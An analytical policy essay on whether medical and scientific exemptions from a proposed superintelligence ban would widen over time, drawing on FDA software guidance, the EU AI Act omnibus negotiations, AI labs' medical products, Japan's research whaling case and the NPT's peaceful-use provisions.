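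Governments have also taken privileges away from powerful industries. When Stigler wrote in 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Congress deregulated the airlines seven years after he wrote and later abolished the board. Yandle attributes airline deregulation partly to rising energy prices, new aircraft and research on the costs of regulation, and also credits individuals such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the board. Kay wrote in 2004 that the harm from restrictive licensing, such as taxi licensing, was usually irreversible. About a decade later, according to the economics teaching site Living Economics, Uber had brought the market for taxi medallions close to collapse, and many owners owed more than their medallions were worth.

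These cases are less reassuring for a superintelligence ban than they look. Deregulation removed rules that had protected airlines and taxi owners from competitors, so it allowed more activity, whereas narrowing an exemption from a ban means forbidding something that companies already do. New technology helped break the taxi monopoly, but in AI it could just as easily create demand for wider exemptions.

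The measured effects of lobbying are often small. Fotak and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found it had little or no influence on policy. Stigler's own tests were weak too. He tried to predict when states began to license eleven occupations from each occupation's size and concentration in cities, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. One of his better results was that states with many livestock licensed veterinarians later. Livestock farmers were the vets' main customers, so this fits his view that organized customers can delay a rule that would cost them money. ProMarket, published by a research center named after Stigler, lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses in his article.

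Small average effects may not carry over to AI, because a leading laboratory would have far more at stake than the $51 million a typical importer gained. But the laboratory would also attract much more attention from journalists and opponents than a company importing a chemical or a machine part.

Finally, the best-known examples of exemption creep are a biased sample, because people write about exemptions that grew and tend to ignore those that stayed the same. Imagine 100 exemptions, of which 20 grew. If historians wrote about 18 of those 20 but only four of the other 80, then 82% of the published cases would show growth, although the true rate was 20%. The tariff studies largely avoid this problem by including both successful and failed requests. But each covers only a few years, so they can't show how often exemptions grow over decades. Nobody appears to have followed a representative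 sample of exemptions for that long.

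## How medical and research exemptions have moved in software and AI law

American law exempts some medical software from device regulation, and the European Union's AI Act exempts some AI built for research. Critics of a medical exemption from a superintelligence ban predict that it would widen, and they can test that prediction on both laws. The American exemption narrowed in 2022 and widened in 2026. The European research exemption has not changed, but device makers have spent about a year trying to get medical AI exempted from most of the Act. By December 2026 they had lost once and were trying again.

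### Software that advises doctors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device is broad enough to include software. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took several kinds of software out of that definition. One kind is clinical decision support, meaning programs that give doctors information or advice about a patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists four criteria that a program has to meet:

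1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets them check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyzes medical scans fails the first criterion, so the FDA still regulates it. A program that warns doctors about harmful drug interactions can meet all four. Congress also let the FDA bring exempt software back under regulation if the agency finds that serious harm to patients is reasonably likely.

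This is a scope limit because Congress changed the definition of a device. Somebody still has to interpret the criteria, and the FDA has changed its interpretation several times, so campaigners who hope a scope limit will give lobbyists less to influence than an exemption would may be disappointed.

The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019. In the 2019 draft, it proposed "enforcement discretion" for some low-risk software that might not meet the criteria for exemption, meaning it would call the software a device but not enforce the rules. The final guidance of September 2022 dropped this policy, according to National Law Review. The FDA also read the criteria strictly. Software counted as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a disease, or was meant for urgent decisions, although the Cures Act doesn't mention urgency.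 Baumhardt, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption*, concluded that the guidance would significantly narrow what Congress had exempted.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance:

| What the software does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a single treatment | Regulated | Rules not enforced if only one option is clinically appropriate |
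| Calculates the risk of a disease | Regulated | Rules not enforced in some cases |
| Supports urgent decisions | Regulated | Regulated, mainly under the fourth criterion instead of the third |
| Analyses a scan | Regulated | Regulated |

Small differences in what a program predicts, or in the data it uses, can determine whether it needs FDA review. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes a program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA won't require review of that program, but it will if the program predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours or uses genetic data whose relevance nobody has established. The FDA doesn't say how far ahead a prediction has to look to avoid review. Covington points out that the FDA also doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one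 treatment is appropriate.

This kind of creep is a broader reading of an unchanged statute. In the two rows of the table that changed, the FDA said only that it would not enforce the rules, not that the software meets the criteria. It can therefore change its mind without going back to Congress.

On the same day, the FDA loosened its policy on "general wellness" products such as fitness trackers. It had earlier sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of wearable sensors, because it considered estimating blood pressure inherently a medical use. Under the new policy, a wearable can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if it is non-invasive and its maker avoids medical claims. Gonzalez and Newberger expect many more products to reach the market without review.

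### Who wanted the American change

The FDA made both changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI.

Software companies had wanted the guidance changed since 2022. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw it. Covington also lists Bill Cassidy, the Republican who then chaired the Senate health committee, among the critics. They argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote and that these were holding back useful software. Accusing an agency of exceeding its powers is quite different from asking it for a favour.

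The complaint had merit, because a rule that favours lists pushes the developer to add worse options when only one drug suits a patient. The wellness policy also removed an inequality. Large companies had sold unregulated heart-rate monitors for years, while Gonzalez and Newberger say that smaller, more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products and learned that theirs were devices. Covington says most of the FDA's policy on decision support stayed the same, so it doesn't see a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

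Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had been too cautious at times, but wonder whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. A risk score that nobody has properly validated can mislead a doctor. Makary's stated reason was the burden of regulation, and neither law firm mentions new evidence that the software was safer than the FDA thought in 2022. The change may well have been right, but it was a trade-off between safety and innovation, or a correction of the FDA's legal reading, rather than a response to new evidence.

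The exemption is larger than it was in 2022, but compared with 2019 it has shrunk and then partly recovered. The FDA's earlier drafts would also have left alone some software for patients, and the 2026 guidance does not restore that proposal. Critics who expect exemptions only to widen need to explain why the FDA tightened this one in 2022, when the industry wanted the opposite.

### The research exclusion in the AI Act

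The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

The word "sole" keeps Article 2(6) narrow. A university that builds a model only to study how proteins fold can rely on the exemption, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't, even if thousands of scientists use the chatbot. The Act's preamble makes clear that other systems remain covered when researchers use them.

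The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, left this exclusion out of its 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, added it during negotiations. The preamble gives freedom of science and support for innovation as reasons. The exclusion appears unchanged since then, as the official summary of the 2026 amendments to the Act, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, lists no change to it.

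That stability is weak evidence, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. A company gains little by stretching an exemption from duties it doesn't have yet.

Article 2(8) would also be a poor model for a superintelligence ban. Its exemption for development before release makes sense in the AI Act, which mostly protects people from products that somebody sells or uses. A ban is supposed to stop anyone from building the system at all, so the same exemption would permit nearly everything the ban was meant to prevent.

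### Why medical AI counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act does not exempt medicine. It treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product that an independent body has to check under certain other EU laws. Most medical AI falls into this group. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says that only a narrow category of devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, may avoid the high-risk classification.

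Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data and make human oversight possible. Hospitals that use these systems also have duties, such as monitoring them. These requirements add to those in the EU's two regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests.

An annex to the AI Act sorts products into two lists that determine how much of the Act applies to them. Products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, mostly follow their own safety laws. If legislators moved medical devices from Section A to Section B, the devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but would lose most of the duties that come with that label. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements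 would then apply only if the Commission imposed them through a further legal act.

### The first attempt to move medical devices

The Commission proposed this move on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider reform of the device regulations, which had caused problems. Manufacturers had withdrawn critical devices from the market and some were in short supply, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the reform. The Commission wanted cheaper, more predictable certification and a single set of rules for devices that contain AI.

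It published an estimate of the savings but no impact assessment, because it said the key features of the existing law would not change. That reasonably describes much of the reform, but not a clause that would take medical AI out of most of the AI Act.

The Commission had already proposed a faster bill in November 2025, the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that included a delay to the high-risk requirements. It did not move medical devices, but industry saw a chance to have Parliament add that change. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the association took its case directly to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, together with DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, and COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health software. They asked for "regulatory coherence", arguing that the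 device rules were already rigorous and that a second layer added paperwork without making anyone safer.

On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that went much further than the Commission's proposal. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary of the amendments, says that every law in Section A would move to Section B, including those on medical devices. In about three months, the exemption that the Commission had proposed for one industry had grown to cover twelve product laws. The medical exemption did not necessarily lead to the others, since German manufacturers were pressing for relief of their own.

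The Council resisted, and Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* reports that the Council shared civil society groups' concern that other product laws don't deal adequately with the risks of AI. A round of talks failed in April, and on the night of 6 May negotiators reached a deal that moved only machinery. MedTech Europe credits "sustained pressure from Germany" for the machinery exemption and concedes that the deal was not what it wanted for medical devices. In this negotiation, backing from a powerful government helped an industry more than having a sympathetic purpose did.

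Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed. Although medical devices stayed in Section A, their makers gained something:

- **More time:** the high-risk requirements for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe counts this as a two-year delay, but the original date for these products was August 2027.
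- **A narrower definition:** AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a "safety component", provided that a failure would not endanger anyone. This probably matters less for software that is itself a medical device.
- **A route to further relief:** the Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where another law has similar requirements. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* says that it will do this through implementing acts, which don't need a new vote in Parliament.

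All three are amendments to the text, though the last lets the Commission widen the relief later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time.

### The second attempt

On the day of the deal, MedTech Europe called the reform of the device regulations "the critical vehicle" for concerns that the omnibus had left unresolved. That reform still contained the Commission's proposal to move medical devices to Section B, but different people handled it. In Parliament, the health committee led instead of the consumer protection and civil liberties committees, and in the Council, officials who specialise in medicines and devices examined it. According to the Council of the EU, several governments supported limiting how the AI Act applies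 to medical devices by June, though some wanted to strengthen the Commission's powers to write AI rules for the sector.

The industry describes the move as a correction. MedTech Europe says in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that Parliament's March position did not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for devices. The same requirements would apply to manufacturers through the device regulations, and one assessment would cover everything. The argument is fair if the Commission copies the requirements across fully and on time.

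Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by three law and technology academics, disputes that condition. The requirements would depend on future legal acts with no guaranteed date or content, while hospitals are already using the systems. The device regulations also focus on manufacturers, so hospitals would have no comparable duty to monitor their AI or train their staff. The academics also argue that there is little duplication to remove, because manufacturers can already include the AI Act's checks in the existing device assessment.

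Their objection about hospitals is the hardest to answer because copying rules for manufacturers would not replace duties on users. The dispute over duplication depends on how well a combined assessment works in practice, which nobody will know until the requirements apply.

Doctors, patient organisations and the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, have also opposed the move. In September, the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) of a "sector exit" from the AI Act alongside the device reform. Some of its members are paid to certify medical devices, so they have a commercial reason to want more inspection.

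The health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests the committee kept some form of the move. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. For now, medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules, whose start date has been postponed.

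### How far the comparison with a ban goes

All of these rules concern products that are legal to make and sell, so an exemption saves a company time and money. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the machinery exemption saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. An exemption from a superintelligence ban would let an AI laboratory build something otherwise illegal, so both the laboratory and its opponents would have much more at stake.

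Mistakes are also easier to correct in medical software. If a risk score that escaped review misleads doctors, some patients may suffer, but the FDA can start enforcing its rules again. Regulators who wrongly exempted a superintelligence might not be able to correct the mistake. Exemptions could therefore widen at a rate that is tolerable for medical software but far too fast for a superintelligence ban.

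How these decisions were made is more likely to carry over. The FDA loosened its policy in a day, without consultation, because it only had to reinterpret a law. The European device makers needed Parliament and the Council to change a law, and after a year they had a postponement and a pending bill. An agency can also tighten its reading just as quickly, as the FDA did in 2022. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the expectation that exemptions change more easily when officials can change them without legislation.

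The alliances may not carry over to a superintelligence ban, because some patient groups that opposed the European change might welcome a wider exemption if it could lead to cures.

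## Presenting general-purpose models as scientific or medical tools

A company can sometimes bring a product under an exemption just by describing it differently. A laboratory that sells one general model to hospitals, drug companies and programmers can truthfully call it a medical tool, a research tool or a coding tool. Each customer gets the same model, with the same ability to write software, make plans or help design its successor.

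Relabelling is easier with AI than with most products. If a park bans vehicles but exempts ambulances, a driver has to equip a car like an ambulance to pass it off as one. A company can present a general-purpose model as a medical tool by changing only its advertising, because the model can already answer medical questions.

Companies build AI for medicine and science in three ways. They can give a general model a new interface, medical instructions, and links to patient records or research databases. They can fine-tune a general model by training it further on material from one field. Or they can train a separate model for one task, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. Only these separate models could keep improving under an exemption that did not cover new general models.

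The companies' descriptions in the examples below show how little a regulator could learn from a product's stated purpose. These companies aren't evading a superintelligence ban, since they don't face one, and people use most of the products for real medical and scientific work.

### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

In June 2025 Microsoft announced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, described it as a virtual panel of doctors that correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of very difficult cases, compared with 20% for human doctors.

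The diagnostic panel in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) is a single language model playing five roles. One role ranks the three most likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The researchers did not retrain the model for this. They developed the instructions mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and got their best results with another OpenAI model, o3.

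The test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file provides only the information requested, and another model grades the diagnosis. The system also adds up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
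|---|---|---|
| 21 US and UK physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison is unfair to the doctors. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they had to work without search engines or other online sources. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Microsoft calls MAI-DxO a research demonstration and says it is not approved for clinical use.

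The medical instructions did help. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. By itself, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

But most of the accuracy came from the general model. Without any medical instructions, o3 beat the doctors by about 59 percentage points, and MAI-DxO added at most another seven. These figures are approximate because the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases. Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO also improved models from several other companies, by an average of 11 points. An exemption for diagnostic software would therefore help MAI-DxO little unless it also covered models like o3, which OpenAI sold for many other uses.

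Microsoft is now building another medical system with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that will own the result. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes it as a frontier model "designed specifically for healthcare" but doesn't specify whether it is built on a general-purpose model. If it is, the system belongs with the fine-tuned products, whoever owns it.

The word "superintelligence", like the word "medical", is a poor guide to what a ban covers. A system that diagnosed every disease better than any doctor but could do nothing else would fall outside the main definition in the Sanders-Casar bill.

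### Lila's "scientific superintelligence"

Lila Sciences, an American company founded in 2023, has a broader aim. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, defines scientific superintelligence as the ability to carry out the scientific method "beyond human intelligence at every step", Brodsky reports in *The scientific sprint*. Computer scientists also form hypotheses and run experiments, so a system that met this definition could probably automate AI research. That is one of the abilities for which the Sanders-Casar bill would ban a system.

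Lila Sciences makes its models by fine-tuning, or further training, existing reasoning models. These include Nemotron 3, a family of general models that the chip maker NVIDIA lets anyone download. Lila's models propose molecules or materials, automated laboratories test them, and the results become new training data. Lila's *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* (2026) lists early results, including new genetic sequences that could be useful in CAR-T therapy, a treatment that modifies a patient's immune cells.

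Lila Sciences wants one general platform for science, according to its *ouR Mission*, rather than the narrow tools that campaigners recommend. The company expects a general model to apply insights from chemistry to biology, which a model trained only on proteins could not do. It also wants to use far more computing power. Its *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* states that scientific superintelligence requires "the same scale of compute" as the most capable language models.

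An exemption for "scientific AI" would have difficulty excluding Lila, because science is the company's actual business. But if Lila is right about how much generality and compute science needs, the exemption would permit systems about as powerful as those the ban was meant to stop. Lila's published results include useful new sequences and catalysts, but they don't settle whether it is right, because a narrower model might also have found them.

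### Products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a set of products for hospitals, including ChatGPT for Healthcare. It described the models in that product as "built for healthcare" but said all the products ran on GPT-5.2, then its general model. Both statements can be true, because more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 answers from OpenAI's models and the company used their feedback in training. Medicine was therefore one of GPT-5.2's purposes, and a lawyer could find plenty of evidence for that, but the same model also wrote software.

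OpenAI made the June 2026 version of GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, by fine-tuning the general model GPT-5.5 on life-science data, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The two models have comparable abilities outside biology, and the differences are modest even within it. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% against 55.8% in laboratory work. A law that exempted GPT-Rosalind would in effect exempt a general model as capable as GPT-5.5.

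The model is still a serious research tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test in which an earlier version predicted what unpublished RNA sequences do, and the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

OpenAI limits access to GPT-Rosalind because it answers sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 refuses. Customers must show that they do legitimate research with a public benefit, and OpenAI can withdraw access if they use the model for anything else. A regulator could require similar checks as a condition of an exemption. The checks would restrict how customers used the model, but not how its developer used it. They would also apply only after the model had been built, so they could not enforce a ban on building it.

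Anthropic's scientific and medical products are mostly new interfaces for Claude, its general model. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, which added links to research databases, ready-made prompts and instructions for common laboratory procedures. Claude for Healthcare followed in January 2026 with links to insurance rules and medical billing codes. Anthropic said these features built on improvements to Claude's "general intelligence", so in its view progress in general AI was also progress in medical AI.

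Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an application in which a generalist agent coordinates the work and can call on specialised biology models such as OpenFold3, which predicts molecular structures. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said Claude Science let his group analyse inherited genetic risks in about a tenth of the usual time. Under a ban that permitted only specialised models, researchers could still run OpenFold3, but they couldn't get a more capable agent to coordinate the work.

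Google sells or gives away all three kinds of product. AlphaFold is a separate model. MedGemma, which reads medical images and text, is a fine-tuned version of the general model Gemma 3. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) says it retains Gemma's "strong general-purpose capabilities". Co-Scientist, the system that proposed drugs for leukaemia, is a group of agents that run on the general model Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) says the agents can also use AlphaFold, a feature the company is testing with some research partners.

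| Product | Company | How the company built it |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | Microsoft | Medical instructions for unchanged general models |
| Lila's reasoning models | Lila Sciences | Existing models, trained further on scientific data |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | OpenAI | New interface for GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5, trained further on life-science data |
| Claude for Life Sciences, Claude for Healthcare, Claude Science | Anthropic | New interfaces for Claude |
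| Co-Scientist | Google | Agents that run on Gemini |
| MedGemma | Google | Gemma 3, trained further on medical data |
| AlphaFold | Google DeepMind | Separate model |

AlphaFold is the only entry in the table that doesn't need a general model. The table shows that the laboratories most likely to build superintelligence already have medical and scientific products they could cite if a law exempted those fields. It doesn't show that most medical AI is general, because it leaves out many specialised products from smaller companies, such as programs that read scans.

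### Whaling under research permits

Whaling shows what can happen when a ban exempts an activity because of its purpose. Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets a government give its citizens permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government decides how many whales they can kill, and the convention's catch limits don't apply. To avoid waste, the article requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so they can sell the meat.

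Governments made little use of the clause while commercial whaling was legal. Japan killed 840 whales for research in the 31 years before the commercial moratorium, or about 27 a year. The International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, voted for the moratorium in 1982, and it took effect in the 1985–86 season. Japan formally objected, which let it continue commercial whaling for a while, but later withdrew the objection under American pressure.

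The Japanese fleet caught about 1,900 minke whales in its last commercial season in the Antarctic, 1986–87. It returned the next season with research permits and killed fewer than 300. This research program, JARPA, lasted 18 seasons and killed about 6,800 minke whales, nearly 380 a year. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Iceland, Norway and South Korea also issued research permits after the moratorium, though for far fewer whales.

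Japan's Antarctic research catch peaked in 2005–06 at less than half the size of the last commercial catch there. The moratorium therefore still protected many whales, although Japan's annual research catch had grown more than tenfold.

### The 2014 judgment

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling presented as scientific research. In March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits for JARPA II were not "for purposes of scientific research" and that Japan had to revoke them.

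The court asked whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It did not try to define science or discover what Japanese officials wanted. Officials could have other motives, such as keeping whalers employed, as long as the research objectives alone justified what the program did. Selling the meat did not disqualify the program either. But the Japanese government could not settle the question just by declaring that the whaling was research.

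By this standard, the judges accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research, and that killing some whales could be a reasonable way to study them. They found that Japan had not justified the program's actual design and scale:

- Japan had not seriously studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living ones.
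- The target for minke whales was about twice JARPA's, although the two programs had similar aims. Japan also started JARPA II before scientists had finished reviewing the results of JARPA.
- The targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to give reliable answers by Japan's own calculations.
- One aim was to study how whale species compete, but the fleet caught only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks. Its main ship couldn't handle larger fin whales. Japan kept the same aims and the same targets anyway.
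- The program had no end date. After it had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the program's objectives.
- The researchers had worked little with other scientists who studied the Antarctic.

Protesters' ships had obstructed the hunt, which explained part of the shortfall in the catch. The court replied in effect that if the research really needed 850 whales, Japan should have reconsidered its plan when it caught far fewer. A Japanese official had also told parliament that the hunt was needed to supply minke meat, which people prized for eating raw.

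Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, dissented. He thought scientists, not judges, should assess the merits of a research program. The same objection would arise with AI, where a court would have to decide whether a laboratory needed a model of a certain size. But the judges in the whaling case avoided most of the scientific disputes by checking Japan's conduct against its own plan.

### What Japan did next

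Japan said it would respect the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then proposed a new research program with a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. An expert panel convened by the whaling commission concluded in 2015 that Japan had not shown why it needed to kill the whales. Japan went ahead that December and killed 333 whales in each of the next four seasons.

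It also made another lawsuit harder in October 2015, when it stopped accepting the court's authority over disputes about research on marine life.

In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Its commercial quotas have since been smaller than its last research catches, which totalled about 600 whales a year across the Antarctic and North Pacific.

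The judgment led Japan to cut its Antarctic catch target by about 60%. But Japan also learned what a court would look for, and wrote a new plan that gave more attention to methods that didn't kill whales. A company that lost a case over an AI exemption could improve its paperwork in the same way and train a similar model.

### A frontier model "for drug discovery"

Suppose a law bans training runs of more than 10^25 operations but exempts those for drug discovery. A laboratory announces a run of 10^26 operations and says the model will find new medicines. A court could apply the whaling test by asking whether the design and conduct of the run were reasonable for that aim.

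| What the court would examine | In the laboratory's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | It tried smaller, specialised models and recorded where they failed | It tried none, or a specialised program works as well |
| Size of the run | Trial runs showed how much better each increase made its drug predictions | It used all the chips it had, or copied the size of a rival's model |
| Training data | A large share covers chemistry, biology and clinical trials | Nearly all is general text and code, with some biology added at the end |
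| Changes of plan | It revised its research goals when the data or budget changed | It dropped the biology data but kept calling the run drug discovery |
| Duration | It set dates for results and would stop if they were poor | It planned a larger successor whatever happened |
| Results | Other laboratories have tested the molecules it proposed | It has released a coding assistant and hardly any drug research |
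| Partners | Drug companies and hospitals helped design the project | No outside biologist has seen the plan |

Selling the finished model to programmers would not decide the case by itself, just as selling whale meat did not, because the laboratory might need the income to pay for its drug research. But if it had chosen the size of the training run to win programming customers, the drug research alone would not justify the design.

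Comparisons with specialised programs could provide some of the best evidence. OpenAI tested whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could design DNA that binds strongly to certain proteins. The company's threshold was beating a simple, freely available program 80% of the time, and the model fell well short. A laboratory that wanted an exemption only for this task would struggle to explain why it needed a frontier model.

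Drug discovery involves reading papers, planning experiments, writing analysis code and interpreting results, and general ability helps with all of these. Suppose trial runs predict that ten times more training would raise a model's accuracy at spotting toxic compounds from 70% to 74%. That could save patients from dangerous drugs, so the larger run is reasonable for the stated aim. The laboratory could make the same argument for the next tenfold increase. In whale research, a statistician can usually work out when another hundred whales would add almost nothing to the results, but nobody knows of such a point for training general models.

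The whaling test would probably catch a laboratory that had put a medical label on its next product. It could not stop one that sincerely wanted to cure diseases and built a superintelligence to do it, because the test covers only how well the project fits its purpose, not what else the model can do. In whaling, a researcher's sincerity doesn't change the harm done by each kill, and the total harm depends on how many whales are killed. But a single permitted superintelligence project could cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

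A court would also struggle to act in time. The judges ruled against JARPA II more than eight years after it began and nearly four years after Australia sued, but training a frontier model takes months. A regulator could apply the test before training starts, as the MIRI draft's approval clause would allow, but it would have only the laboratory's plan to examine. Much of the evidence against JARPA II, including the missing fin whales and the two papers, existed only because the program had run for years.

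## Peaceful nuclear rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which governments began signing in 1968, gives civilian nuclear energy a stronger legal position than the exemption gave Japan's research whaling. The treaty bans nuclear weapons for nearly all its members but describes peaceful nuclear energy as their "inalienable right". Members are therefore entitled to peaceful use rather than granted it as an exception.

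The treaty is a useful precedent for a superintelligence ban because civilian and military nuclear programs share materials, equipment and experts. Most countries with nuclear power have never tried to build a bomb, but a few have got closer to one by using civilian aid or claiming that their work was civilian.

### What each side promised

Five countries had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty sets no date for them to disarm. Every other member promises under Article II not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and under Article III to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the official text, lists what these countries received in return:

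- Article IV protects their right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
- Article V offers them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals, at a price that excludes research costs.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

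Article II limits the treaty's ban to explosive devices, so power reactors would have been legal even without Article IV. The first half of Article IV added a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the second half added a claim on other countries' help.

### Would countries have joined without Article IV?

The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, had no article on peaceful nuclear rights. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, describes how the article developed. The two superpowers added a single paragraph in August 1967 at the request of countries without nuclear weapons. A month later Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, asked for more. Under his draft, quoted in a State Department cable, countries able to help others "have the duty to contribute". He argued that countries giving up nuclear experiments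 should receive the scientific benefits they would miss.

The superpowers rejected a duty and settled on Nigeria's milder word, "facilitate". Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, still complained that the "ransom" for these countries' signatures was getting out of control.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) uses declassified American documents to explain why the superpowers agreed to Article IV, which protects peaceful nuclear rights. Officials thought other countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status", and Washington and Moscow accepted Mexico's amendments mainly to build support for the treaty. The Americans had wanted to hold Article IV back as a later concession, but the Soviets persuaded them to put it in the draft. The documents are good evidence that negotiators expected the article to win signatures,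 but weaker evidence that it did.

Article IV probably mattered most to industrial countries. West Germany, Italy and Japan were building civilian nuclear industries, and an IAEA account describes fears of industrial espionage by inspectors. These countries also obtained a clause in Article III requiring that inspections not hamper their economies. According to the Acronym Institute, Italy, Germany and other Western European countries insisted that the treaty initially last only 25 years, though members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Governments this cautious would hardly have signed a treaty that left the status of their reactors in doubt.

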